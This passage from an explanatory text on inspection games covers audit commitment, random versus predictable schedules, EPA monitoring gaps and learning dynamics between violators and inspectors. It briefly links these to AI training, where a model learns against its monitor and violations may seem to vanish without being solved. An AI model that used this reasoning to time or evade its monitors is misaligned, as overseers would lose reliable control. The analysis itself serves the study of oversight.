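| Constant cost, false alarms in 10% of checks on honest passengers | 9.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Check costs more than it can find (c > db) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant inspection cannot deter (g > df), with d = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

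### Inspection as a statistical test

In the ticket example, α and d are fixed. In many inspections, the inspector sets them by deciding how suspicious the evidence must look before raising an alarm. The inspected party can also arrange the violation to look as innocent as possible. In their 2002 handbook chapter, Avenhaus and colleagues build the general theory by extending a statistical test to data that somebody may have manipulated. They solve it for two practical problems, accounting for nuclear material and verifying data that the inspected party reports.

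*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) works through the first problem. An inspector takes the amount of material in a plant at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The result should equal the amount in the plant at the end. Any shortfall is called *material unaccounted for*. Since measurement errors alone can produce a shortfall, the inspector raises an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds a chosen threshold.

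A lower threshold catches more thefts and causes more false alarms. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and a thief needs to take an amount equal to one standard deviation of the shortfall. If the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in an honest period, the test detects the theft 26% of the time. Accepting a 20% chance raises detection to 56%.

An ordinary statistical test is used to judge which of two states of nature produced the data. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) point out in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* that in an inspection game, the plant operator chooses the state. The operator also chooses how to steal. With monthly accounts, for instance, the operator could take the whole amount in March or a little every month.

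Avenhaus and Zamir split this problem into two games. The inner game assumes that a theft will take place and fixes the false alarm rate. The inspector chooses a test to maximize the chance of detection, and the operator chooses a plan for the theft to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. For normally distributed errors, the best test adds up the shortfalls from all the periods and ignores how they were spread over time. An error in the inventory at the end of March makes March's shortfall too large and April's too small, or the reverse, so it cancels out in the sum. The operator's best plan spreads the theft so that the monthly pattern gives the inspector no further evidence. If there are two periods and both are measured equally well, the operator takes half in each. These results assume that the operator fixes the plan in advance and that neither side cares when the alarm comes.

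The inner game assumes a violation and leaves out fines, gains and political consequences, so the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, Akira Okada calls this very important for practical applications. An agency can choose its test without first settling how much a state would gain from a bomb. Such payoffs matter only to the question of whether the operator will steal at all.

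That question belongs to the outer game, which fixes the false alarm rate and the violation rate together. Write d(α) for the best detection probability that the inspector can get at false alarm rate α. The inspector looks at the accounts in every period, so the choice of α replaces the choice of how often to check. In the notation used here, Avenhaus and Zamir's two conditions are

d(α*)·f = g + α*·h and v* = e/(e + b·d′(α*)),

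where b is what the inspector gains by catching a theft instead of missing it, and d′ is the extra detection that comes from tolerating slightly more false alarms. The first condition makes the operator indifferent between stealing and complying. The second makes α* the inspector's best choice at that violation rate.

Avenhaus and Zamir also consider a test that carries no information, so that d(α) = α. An alarm is then a random check, and the solution is the same as in the simple game where each side has two choices. With h = 0, e = 5 and b = 95 (a catch worth 100, less the cost of the check), the formulas give an alarm rate of 20% and a violation rate of 5%, as in the train example.

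Better instruments can reduce false alarms and violations without raising the detection probability. Suppose g = 10, f = 50, h = 20, e = 50 and b = 100, and the amount stolen again equals one standard deviation of the shortfall. Solving the two conditions numerically gives a false alarm rate of 3.7%, a detection probability of 21% and a violation rate of 12%. Halving the measurement error reduces the false alarm rate to 0.23% and the violation rate to a little over 1%, but it also slightly reduces the detection probability, to 20%. (These figures are original calculations.) The inspector uses the better instruments almost entirely to avoid false alarms, because detection only has to be high enough to keep theft from paying. Violations fall because the inspector could now catch many more thieves by accepting a few more false alarms, and would do so if theft became more common.

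Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces the false alarm rate in advance would choose this same α*, and that the inspected party would then comply.

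## Committing to inspections in advance and spreading them over time

An inspector who is free to choose whether to check has reason to do so only if some people violate, because only catches repay the cost of checking. Under inspector leadership, the inspector is bound by an announced rate and must check even if no one violates. At any rate above g/(df), violating brings less than complying, so a rate slightly above 20% makes every passenger in the running example pay the fare.

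| Per 1,000 occasions | Discretionary inspector | Inspector bound to just over 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 200 | 200 |
| Spending on checks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations | 50 | 0 |
| Violations caught | 10 | 0 |
| Violations that escape | 40 | 0 |

Both inspectors spend 1 per occasion, but the discretionary inspector gets the money back through ten catches worth 100 each, and the committed inspector catches nobody. Leadership is therefore attractive only to an inspector who minds the violations themselves. Suppose a smuggled shipment does 120 of damage if it gets through and 20 if customs stops it, so that a catch is worth 100. Per 1,000 shipments, the discretionary officer loses 6,000: 4,800 from the 40 that escape, 200 from the 10 that customs stops, and 1,000 for the checks. The committed officer loses only the 1,000. (The worked figures for tickets and customs are original calculations.)

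Von Stengel's general condition is that, at the threshold rate, the inspector must prefer compliance to a violation that an inspection may or may not catch. In the running example, this holds if an uncaught violation causes more than 20 in damage. If it causes less, the inspector would rather invite violations, like the transport company that profited from its own fines.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

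If the announcement works, every check costs 5 and finds nothing, so an inspector who is free to reconsider will cancel the next one. Passengers who expect this will ignore the announcement from the start. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) raised this objection in *The Tax Compliance Game* to models in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announces its audit policy before tax returns arrive, including one that Reinganum and Wilde had published a year earlier. Once the returns are in, the announced policy is usually no longer the best use of the auditors, and taxpayers can foresee this. The 1986 model rules out such "empty threats" by dropping the announcement and having the IRS decide whom to audit after taxpayers report their income.

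An honest majority makes the promise even harder to keep. Graetz and colleagues distinguish taxpayers who weigh the odds of being caught from "habitual compliers", who report correctly regardless. Suppose 97% of passengers always pay out of habit. The other 3% can then dodge the fare on every trip without being checked, because a discretionary inspector in the running example starts checking only when violations reach 5%. A committed inspector could stop them, but only by checking a fifth of all passengers.

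One remedy is to reward the inspector for checks as well as catches. If someone else covers the 5 that each check costs, the inspector no longer needs violations to make checking worthwhile. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) applies a related idea to tax audits. In its model, the government can make binding promises only about the totals of its audit policy, because outsiders can't verify how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers. It can still do as well as under full commitment if it hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends only on those totals, and keeps its promise to the manager. But a manager paid by the number of audits might do them carelessly, which would lower the detection probability.

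Another remedy changes the terms offered to the inspected party. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) models a principal who orders goods from an agent whose production costs may be high or low. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. A principal who cannot commit to audits in advance orders more from a high-cost agent than it would if it knew the costs, and audits more often than a principal who can commit. In the ticket game, inspectors check at the same rate whether or not they can commit, because the gain from dodging is fixed. Here the larger order probably raises the gain from lying, since an agent who exaggerates its costs is overpaid on every unit. This remedy also has drawbacks, because it distorts production and some agents still lie.

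An inspection that finds nothing wrong can also be worth doing, because the inspector learns from it. Graetz and colleagues describe how the IRS audited a random sample of taxpayers line by line in the 1980s, mainly to learn which kinds of return were worth auditing. If the information from each check is worth 3 to the inspector, the net cost of a check falls from 5 to 2, and the violation rate under discretion falls from 5% to 2%. Software can hold an inspector to a commitment more firmly than any of these arrangements, for instance when a developer writes a fixed audit rate into the program that trains an AI model.

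### Penalties and audit costs under commitment

At exactly 20%, passengers do equally well by paying and by dodging, so the result depends on which they choose. Maschler assumed that they would pay. Von Stengel argues that they must pay in any equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector would announce a slightly higher rate.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that agents respond to the principal's audit policy by settling on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. The principal might be an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants report about themselves, and it commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible claim. If the applicants respond in this way, an exactly optimal policy may not exist.

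In their example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Falsely claiming the higher payment costs an applicant 4 if an audit reveals it, and each audit costs the agency 1. If the agency audits a share p of the high claims, a false claim brings 2 − 4p on average and an honest low claim brings 1, so the two are equal at p = 25%. Slightly above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, every low applicant might lie, which would reduce the payoff to 0.25. The agency should therefore audit just over 25% of high claims, though no rate is exactly optimal because a rate closer to 25% would always be slightly better.

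That is harmless in itself, since the paper's algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the upper limit. But the risks in the example are lopsided. An agency that audits 26% of high claims loses about 0.005 compared with the ideal, while one that audits 24% loses more than 1.6. An inspector who doesn't know the threshold precisely is therefore much safer guessing too high.

Das and colleagues also prove that raising penalties or lowering audit costs never reduces the best payoff the principal can secure, or the best total payoff for the principal and agents together. If all penalties double, the principal can halve every audit probability. Each lie then carries the same expected penalty, so the agents have the same equilibria, and the principal collects the same amount in penalties on average while spending half as much on audits.

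This is consistent with the paradox of penalties, because a higher penalty affects the rates in the same way with or without commitment. In the customs example, doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged, at 5% under discretion and zero under commitment. The discretionary officer spends half as much on inspections but also catches half as many violations, so the total loss stays at 6 per shipment. The committed officer has no violations to miss, so the higher penalty saves money on inspections without an offsetting loss, and the total loss falls from 1 to 0.5 per shipment.

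The theorem concerns payoffs, however, and the best policy sometimes tolerates lying. In simulations with three types of applicant, Das and colleagues found that when most applicants really belonged to the highest type, the agency did best to let everyone claim it, since deterring the few liars would have meant auditing many honest people. When they raised the cost of an audit from 0.6 to 0.9 in another simulation, the principal's payoff fell but the best audit probabilities stayed the same, much as the formula g/(df) would suggest, since it doesn't include the monitoring cost.

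### When the budget runs out

A committed inspector who has to deter violations at any price can run out of money. With a budget of B per occasion, the inspector can check at most a share B/c of occasions. Deterrence requires B/c > g/(df), which means

c < B·d·f/g.

In the running example, an inspector with a budget of 2 per trip can deter dodging until a check costs 10. At a cost of 9.90, the inspector can check 20.2% of trips, and nobody dodges. If the cost rises to 10.10, the inspector can check only 19.8% of trips, and everybody dodges.

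If an inspector with the same budget doesn't commit in advance, deterrence fails at the same cost per check, but violations rise before that point, from 5% when a check costs 5 to nearly 10% when it costs almost 10. Under commitment, violations stay at zero until deterrence fails, so the compliance record doesn't show that failure is near. An overseer can still see it coming by tracking the share of the budget needed for deterrence, which rises from 50% to 100% over the same range.

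Failure is this abrupt only because everybody has the same gain from violating. If gains vary, each person has their own threshold. Let F(x) be the share of people whose gain is below x. An inspector who spends the whole budget deters those whose gain is below Bdf/c, and the violation rate is

v = 1 − F(Bdf/c).

The table compares a population in which everyone gains 10 with one in which gains are spread evenly between 5 and 15. The budget is 2 per trip.

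| Cost of a check | Highest affordable inspection rate | Violations, equal gains | Violations, varied gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 9 | 22% | 0% | 39% |
| 11 | 18% | 100% | 59% |
| 12.5 | 16% | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

When gains vary, trouble starts earlier, when a check costs about 6.70, but the inspector has time to notice it and ask for more money.

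An inspector who can no longer afford to deter fare dodging on every line can still protect part of the network. When a check costs 12.5, spreading checks evenly gives an inspection rate of 16%, which deters nobody if everyone gains 10 by dodging. The same budget pays for a 20% rate on four-fifths of the lines. If the inspector announces that rate for those lines and leaves the rest unchecked, only a fifth of trips go unpaid. This works only if dodgers can't switch to the unchecked lines.

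When the inspector checks claims, a budget large enough to deter lying while everyone is honest may be too small once applicants start lying. In the two-payment example from Das and colleagues, only half of the applicants make a high claim if everyone is honest, so auditing just over 25% of those claims takes about one audit for every eight applicants. If everyone makes a high claim, the same budget covers only an eighth of the claims. Lying then brings 2 − 4/8 = 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for honesty, so applicants keep lying. Das and colleagues prove that no audit policy can rule out this equilibrium if the budget is at or below one audit per four applicants. An audit office could therefore work well for years and then fail after a sudden wave of false claims, without any change in its costs.

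### A fixed number of visits

So far the inspector has treated every occasion alike. Arms control treaties often allow a fixed number of visits instead, and the inspected party can count them. Dresher's 1962 game is about how to spread such visits over time.

The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection, and the inspected party wants to violate once. An uncaught violation is worth 1 to the violator and −1 to the inspector, a caught violation is worth −1 to the violator and 1 to the inspector, and any other outcome is worth zero to both. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the inspected party can violate in the other one without being caught.

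Let p be the probability of an inspection in the first period. Violating in that period gains the violator (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. A violator who waits sees whether the inspector comes. If the inspector does, violating in the second period is safe and gains 1. If not, the inspector will come in the second period, so the violator does best to comply and gets 0. Waiting therefore gains p on average. The two options are equal when 1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3. The violator then expects to gain 1/3, and the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. By a similar calculation, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

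Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. Let n be the number of periods left and k the number of inspections left. Let ρ be the violator's net loss when caught, divided by the gain from an uncaught violation. Dresher's game has ρ = 1, and the running example has ρ = 40/10 = 4. Write W(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and define

S(n, k) = W(n, 0)·ρᵏ + W(n, 1)·ρᵏ⁻¹ + … + W(n, k).

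As long as there are more periods than inspections left, the inspector comes in the current period with probability

S(n − 1, k − 1) / S(n, k).

If the inspected party plans a single violation worth 1, its expected gain is W(n − 1, k)/S(n, k). With two periods and one inspection, S(2, 1) = ρ + 2 = 3 and S(1, 0) = 1, so the expected gain is 1/3, which matches Dresher's result.

The inspector tends to hold visits back, because a visit deters violations only until it is used. With one visit a year and the penalties of the running example, the inspector visits in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/16 and in December with probability 5/16. With three visits, the probability of a visit in January is 15.5%, compared with 25% under an even spread. The spread is even only when ρ = 0, meaning that a caught violator loses the gain but faces no further penalty.

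The formula also covers inspected parties who plan several violations, some more valuable than others. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. The inspector's probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side plans or what each is worth. This is useful in practice because an inspector who skipped a period usually can't know whether a violation happened then. Von Stengel proves that the probabilities have this property only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it.

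Von Stengel then lets the inspector commit to the schedule, for example by using a roulette wheel that the other side can check. The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but the inspected party now complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. The inspected party's expected gain is unchanged, but the inspector does better because in this version of the game even a caught violation is worse for the inspector than compliance.

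Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an uncaught violation and 0.5 from a caught one. With twelve months, three visits, ρ = 4 and a single planned violation, committing in advance reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.87 to 0.22. The 0.22 is the probability that the third visit comes before December, leaving at least one month unguarded.

The remaining violations come from the quota. Three visits a year average one month in four. The inspector could keep that average by deciding each month independently at random, with a 25% chance of a visit. A violation in any month would then have an expected payoff of 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −2.5, so nobody would violate. Under this scheme, the inspected party can never know that the year's visits are over. The inspector would have to accept that some years bring six visits and others none, which a treaty or an annual budget may not allow. Von Stengel suggests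 that future treaties could make a similar change by fixing an overall frequency of inspections and a public way of drawing lots.

### Random and predictable schedules

Announcing how often inspections happen has a different effect from announcing when they happen. If the transport company checks everybody on one announced day in five, passengers pay on that day and dodge the fare on the other four, so the violation rate is 80%. Checking a random fifth of passengers every day takes the same number of checks and keeps the violation rate at zero.

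A weakness of random checks is that nobody can easily tell whether the inspector is doing them. A customs officer who keeps the promise loses 1 per shipment, compared with 6 if smugglers stop believing it and return to the equilibrium without commitment. Skipping a check saves the officer 5 once, but losing the smugglers' belief means losing an extra 5 on every later shipment. An officer who cares about the future would therefore keep checking, provided that smugglers notice a skipped check. But when only 20% of shipments are checked at random, smugglers see no inspection four times out of five anyway. They would need records of more than a thousand shipments to tell a rate of 18% from one of 20%.

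Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model this problem in *Relational Enforcement*. A firm stays compliant or noncompliant for a while, then switches at a random moment. Effort makes compliance more likely. The inspector can see whether the firm is compliant only by paying for a visit, but the firm can also report a lapse itself. In the best equilibrium for an inspector who cannot commit, visits come at fixed intervals that the firm knows in advance. If the inspector misses one, the firm expects no further oversight and stops making an effort. The inspector keeps visiting to prevent this.

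Random visits cannot improve on this. An inspector without commitment will choose at random among several dates only if they are all equally good for the inspector. Always coming on the earliest of those dates is therefore no worse for the inspector than the random schedule, and it gives the firm at least as strong a reason to comply.

In this equilibrium, a firm that reports a lapse pays a steady fine and receives no visits until it has recovered. It also pays a one-off fine, which is smaller if it reports soon after the last visit and larger if it reports later. Without the smaller fine for early reports, a firm might keep quiet and hope to recover before the next visit.

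Predictable visits work in this model because neglect has effects that an inspector can find later. If a firm neglects a filter in May, an inspector may still find it broken in June, whereas a ticket check in June reveals nothing about trips in May. Wagner and Knoepfle show that visits have to come close together when the firm's condition changes very often, and that their total cost grows without limit as the changes become more frequent. Visits also have to be frequent when the condition hardly ever changes, because effort then makes little difference from one moment to the next. The intervals can be longest when the condition changes at an intermediate rate.

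An inspector who can commit does better with random visits even when neglect leaves traces, because the firm then never has a safe period in which to recover. Wagner and Knoepfle note that an inspector can get some of this benefit in practice by having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or by keeping public records that anyone can verify. Such records would also solve the smugglers' counting problem, since everyone could pool the evidence. Wagner and Knoepfle are wary of random visits without these safeguards. When the US board that oversees company auditors announced in 2020 that it would select more audits for inspection at random, they warned that this, combined with weaker reporting standards, might undermine its oversight in the long run.

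Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved in 2003 that a repeated game can also sustain random inspections without commitment. In their model, according to Wagner and Knoepfle, the inspected party doesn't see inspections, and only an inspection at the time of a violation can reveal it. Some violations must continue because the inspector shows that inspections are taking place by catching violations. Fewer violations are needed when the players are more patient.

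### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The United States unintentionally ran a large test of predictable monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in the air and uses about 1,200 monitoring sites to decide which counties meet them. Counties that fail face stricter rules for factories and may lose federal highway money. Many sites take a sample only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA used to publish a year ahead. A technician has to collect each sample in person, and a regular schedule keeps the work manageable.

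*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the five unmonitored days of the six-day schedule. Near 1,193 sites on that schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it.

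It is hard to think of another explanation, because hardly anything else in nature or the economy follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around sites that monitored every day, or around sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared, although the calendar continued at other sites. It disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been holding pollution down on monitored days without polluting more later to compensate.

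A fare dodger who knew the inspection dates would always pay on those days and always dodge on the others. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is much smaller, probably because few polluters can change their output from one day to the next, and because the EPA judges a whole county by averages over several years. Individual factories gain little from cheating alone. Local governments have more at stake, and they also have the forecasts. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

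More frequent monitoring may be a cheap remedy. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring, so six times as many samples cost about twice as much.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) is less reassuring about the three-day schedule. It found that pollution from 2014 to 2020 was about 9% higher when three-day sites were off, while its result for six-day sites was inconclusive. A separate site-by-site comparison found that 36% of the sites that didn't monitor daily had worse air on average when they were off, compared with under 4% of daily sites. The two studies covered different years and used different data. Zou used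 only satellite readings, while the Office used estimates that combine satellite data, weather and ground monitor readings. Those estimates might shift slightly whenever a monitor goes offline, which could account for part of the gap.

The inspectors also found pollution about 4% higher when daily sites were off. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so a published calendar can't explain this. The inspectors suggested that local agencies may schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, though they found no proven case. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

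The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024. This makes it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but state and local agencies still receive the dates because they run the sites, and Zou's evidence points mainly to local governments. If samples come at regular intervals, anyone who learns one date can also work out the rest. The EPA accepted a second recommendation from its Office of Inspector General, to screen regularly with other measurements, such as satellite data. This avoids both problems because these measurements also cover the days when the monitors are off.

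## How the two rates move when both sides learn

In the running example's mixed equilibrium, passengers dodge the fare on 5% of trips and inspectors check 20%. Nobody knows these figures at the start. Passengers learn from their own and other people's fines and free rides, and inspectors learn from the results of their checks. The equilibrium conditions show where the two rates would balance, but not whether learning leads there.

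The standard model of such learning is a pair of *replicator equations*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A choice spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage:

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(g − dfm)

dm/dt = m(1 − m)(dbv − c)

On the left, dv/dt and dm/dt mean the change in each rate over time. On the right, d is still the detection probability. The last bracket is the average advantage of violating over complying in the equation for v, and of checking over staying away in the equation for m. The factors v(1 − v) and m(1 − m) make change slow when nearly everybody behaves alike. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive equations of this form from a model in which people copy more successful peers.

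To put the equations on a calendar, suppose that each unit of payoff advantage raises the odds of the better choice by 1% a day. If nobody checks tickets, dodging is worth 10 more than paying, and the odds of dodging grow by about 10% a day. (The learning speed is invented, and the worked figures for the ticket example are original calculations.)

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose 5% of passengers initially dodge fares and inspectors check only 10% of trips. Dodging pays at that inspection rate, so it spreads. More dodging makes checks more rewarding, so inspections rise too. Dodging peaks at 10.9%, when the inspection rate reaches 20%.

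From then on, dodging loses money, so it declines. Checks still pay for themselves while more than 5% of passengers dodge, so inspectors keep adding them until dodging falls to that level, when they are checking 33% of trips. They then cut back. Dodging keeps falling until the inspection rate is back down to 20%, reaching a low of 1.7%. It then rises while inspectors keep cutting, until they check 10% of trips and 5% of passengers dodge, as at the start.

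The loop closes because one quantity never changes along the way:

H = c·ln v + (db − c)·ln(1 − v) + g·ln m + (df − g)·ln(1 − m).

H is highest at the equilibrium and falls with distance from it in every direction, so the two rates travel around a contour line of H determined by their starting point. If a strike or a cold winter pushes the rates onto a different loop, they stay there instead of returning to the old loop or settling at the equilibrium.

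Over a full cycle, the inspection and violation rates average their equilibrium values. The logarithm of the odds of dodging changes at the rate g − dfm. The odds return to their starting value after a full cycle, so these changes sum to zero and the average inspection rate must be g/(df). By the same argument for the inspectors, the average violation rate is c/(db). In *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, Andreozzi (2002) had already found that violations average their equilibrium rate, even when some players stick to a cautious strategy that guarantees them their equilibrium payoff. In the ticket game, these players are the passengers who always pay and the inspectors who never check.

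Over a full cycle, ln(1 − v) also returns to its starting value, so the share of trips with a caught dodger averages 5% × 20% = 1%, as in equilibrium. A report covering whole cycles would therefore show the same total checks, violations and catches as if both rates had stayed at equilibrium. The paradox of penalties also holds, since the average violation rate still doesn't depend on f.

Close to the equilibrium, the two rates oscillate around it. A small excess of inspections lowers the violation rate at a speed of v*(1 − v*)·df per unit of excess, and a small excess of violations raises the inspection rate at a speed of m*(1 − m*)·db. The period of a small cycle is 2π divided by the square root of the product of these two speeds. Ishikawa and Fontanari give the same formula in different notation. In the ticket example, the period is 102 days. If a check cost 1 instead of 5, it would be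 223 days, because changes spread slowly when only 1% of passengers dodge.

### What makes the swings shrink

Small additions to the model turn the closed loops into spirals. Whether a spiral runs inwards or outwards near the equilibrium depends on how a deviation in each rate feeds back on that same rate. The sum of these two feedbacks in the linearised equations is called the *trace*. In the basic model, both feedbacks are zero.

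Suppose the marginal cost of inspection rises with the inspection rate, so that C′(m) replaces c in the inspectors' equation. An inspection rate that is too high now makes the next check more expensive, which pushes the rate back down. The trace becomes

−m*(1 − m*)·C″(m*),

where C″ is the slope of the marginal cost. It is negative whenever marginal cost rises, so the rates spiral in. With C′(m) = 25m, each turn leaves a swing at only 12% of its former size. A much gentler rise also works. If the first check costs 4 and the last costs 9, each turn shrinks the swing by about a third. When each further check costs less than the last, the sign flips and the swings grow.

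The inspector in the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues also has rising marginal costs, but it always moves straight to the best inspection rate. In the example with C′(m) = 25m, the two rates don't cycle under such an inspector, and a small excess of violations halves about every seven days.

A little random experimentation has a similar effect. If one passenger and one inspector in every thousand choose by coin toss each day, regardless of past results, the balance point barely moves, to 4.8% violations and 22% inspections, but the swings shrink by 45% with each turn of the cycle. People do try things for no good reason, so lasting regular cycles may be rarer than the basic equations suggest.

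### What learning theory proves

The replicator equations belong to a large family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. A player using such a rule favours the options with the highest total payoff so far, with a mathematical penalty for concentrating too heavily on one of them. The family also includes a form of gradient descent, the method behind most AI training.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that in continuous time these rules cycle in any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every option. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so it cannot converge. The result still holds if the two players use different rules from the family, or if either player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number.

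The ticket game is not zero-sum as written, but we can make it zero-sum by adjusting the payoffs. These learners respond only to differences between their own options, so a payment they can't influence doesn't affect them. We charge the inspector 20 for every dodged fare, whether or not there is a check. We then double the passenger's payoffs and add 5 for every check. The inspector's four payoffs become 75, −5, −20 and 0, and the passenger's are the same numbers with opposite signs.

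In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader learning in games with any finite number of players and options. They call an equilibrium asymptotically stable if paths that start nearby stay nearby and eventually reach it. Under this kind of learning, only a *strict* equilibrium, where each player has a single best response, can be asymptotically stable, so no fully mixed equilibrium is. In the proof, they show that a cloud of starting points, measured by accumulated payoffs, keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink onto a point in the interior. The inspection game has no strict equilibrium, so these learners have no equilibrium to settle on.

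The inward spirals don't contradict this theorem. It assumes that a player's average payoff changes at a constant rate as the player shifts from one option to the other, and a rising marginal cost makes that rate vary. Coin tossing is not one of the learning rules the theorem covers.

Swings in the two rates grow more when both sides learn in discrete steps than when they learn continuously, because each step follows a straight line from a curved path and lands slightly outside the loop. If passengers and inspectors both revise their behaviour once a day, a small swing grows by 21% with each full cycle. If they revise once a week and move seven times as far each time, it nearly quadruples with each cycle.

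Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a general version of this result for *multiplicative weights*, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equations. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, it moves play away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where the probability of some option is close to zero. This holds even if the players use different step sizes or gradually reduce them. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that a constant step has this effect however small it is, unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities forever keep falling almost to zero and rising again. An overseer facing such a learner could therefore see violations almost disappear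 many times without having solved the problem.

When people say that such learners converge to equilibrium, they usually mean that the average frequencies do. Follow-the-regularized-leader rules are *no-regret* rules, meaning that a player who uses one earns, on average in the long run, at least as much as the best fixed choice would have earned. In two-player zero-sum games, this brings the average frequencies to equilibrium, but it doesn't constrain what happens on a given day.

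Several changes limit the outward drift:

- Rising marginal cost can outweigh it. With C′(m) = 25m, small swings in the ticket example still shrink if both sides revise at least every ten days or so. With longer gaps they grow.
- Taking turns helps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that when one side updates only after seeing the other's latest move, gradient learners in adversarial games cycle within bounds.
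- Learners can also anticipate. An "optimistic" rule counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, and so extrapolates the trend. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights does reach the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

The optimistic result assumes that each side can respond to the other's probabilities, but an inspector sees only individual passengers' tickets. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) finds that when learners see only each other's actual choices, their mixed strategies fail to converge in two-option games with a mixed equilibrium. Developers who train a model and its monitor against each other control both the step size and the order of updates, so they can use more of these remedies than a transport company can.

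### When one side learns faster

Inspectors may need a new budget before they can respond, while passengers hear within days that they can ride free. Learning speeds don't change the average rates, but they strongly affect the peaks. Each case in the table starts from the same point as before, with 5% of passengers dodging fares and 10% of trips checked.

| Inspectors' learning speed, relative to passengers' | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate | Average violation rate |
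|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.02% | 32% | 5% |
| Equal | 1.7% | 10.9% | 5% |
| Ten times | 3.7% | 6.6% | 5% |

In all three cases the inspection rate swings between 10% and 33%. Slow inspectors keep cutting back long after dodging has become profitable, and by the time they respond, a third of passengers are riding free. If harm is proportional to the number of violations, swings in the violation rate don't change the average harm. They matter when harm depends on crossing a threshold, as with a reservoir that can absorb only a certain amount of pollution.

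Ishikawa and Fontanari solve the extreme case in which inspectors respond almost instantly at a constant cost per check, and find that inspectors flip between checking everybody and checking nobody. In the ticket example, if 10% of passengers are dodging at the start, inspectors alternate between checking every trip for about 4 days and checking none for about 17, while dodging moves between 2% and 10%. Checks still cover 20% of trips on average. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector responds just as fast but doesn't flip, because each additional check costs more than the last, which makes an intermediate rate the best response.

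### How much depends on the copying rule

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations, usually with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. In these populations, chance tended to eliminate crime when penalties were either high or very light.

The deterministic equations show why. In one set of their simulations, the gain from crime was 5, a check cost 1, and catching an offender was worth 4. Half the citizens began as offenders, and half the inspectors began as active. Under the equations, crime swings between 8% and 50% with a penalty of 10, and between 0.04% and 92% with a penalty of 100. Since 0.04% of 1,000 citizens is less than one person, crime usually dies out in the first trough under the larger penalty. If it survived, or if somebody later reintroduced it, the next peak could be far higher than under the smaller penalty.

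When the penalty is only slightly larger than the gain from crime, the two rates move close to the point where every inspector checks. Once no idle inspectors remain, crime brings a net loss and gradually disappears. At intermediate penalties, the rates reach either of these outcomes less often, and chance may eliminate checking instead, leaving nothing to deter crime.

In the simulations, someone who meets a more successful peer copies that peer with a probability equal to the payoff gap between them divided by the largest gap possible in *either* group. With a penalty of 100, that largest gap is 95. A punished offender who meets a law-abiding citizen therefore always switches to obeying the law, but an idle inspector who meets a colleague who has just caught an offender copies that colleague only 3% of the time. Under this copying rule, citizens react strongly to a high penalty while inspectors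 hardly change their behavior.

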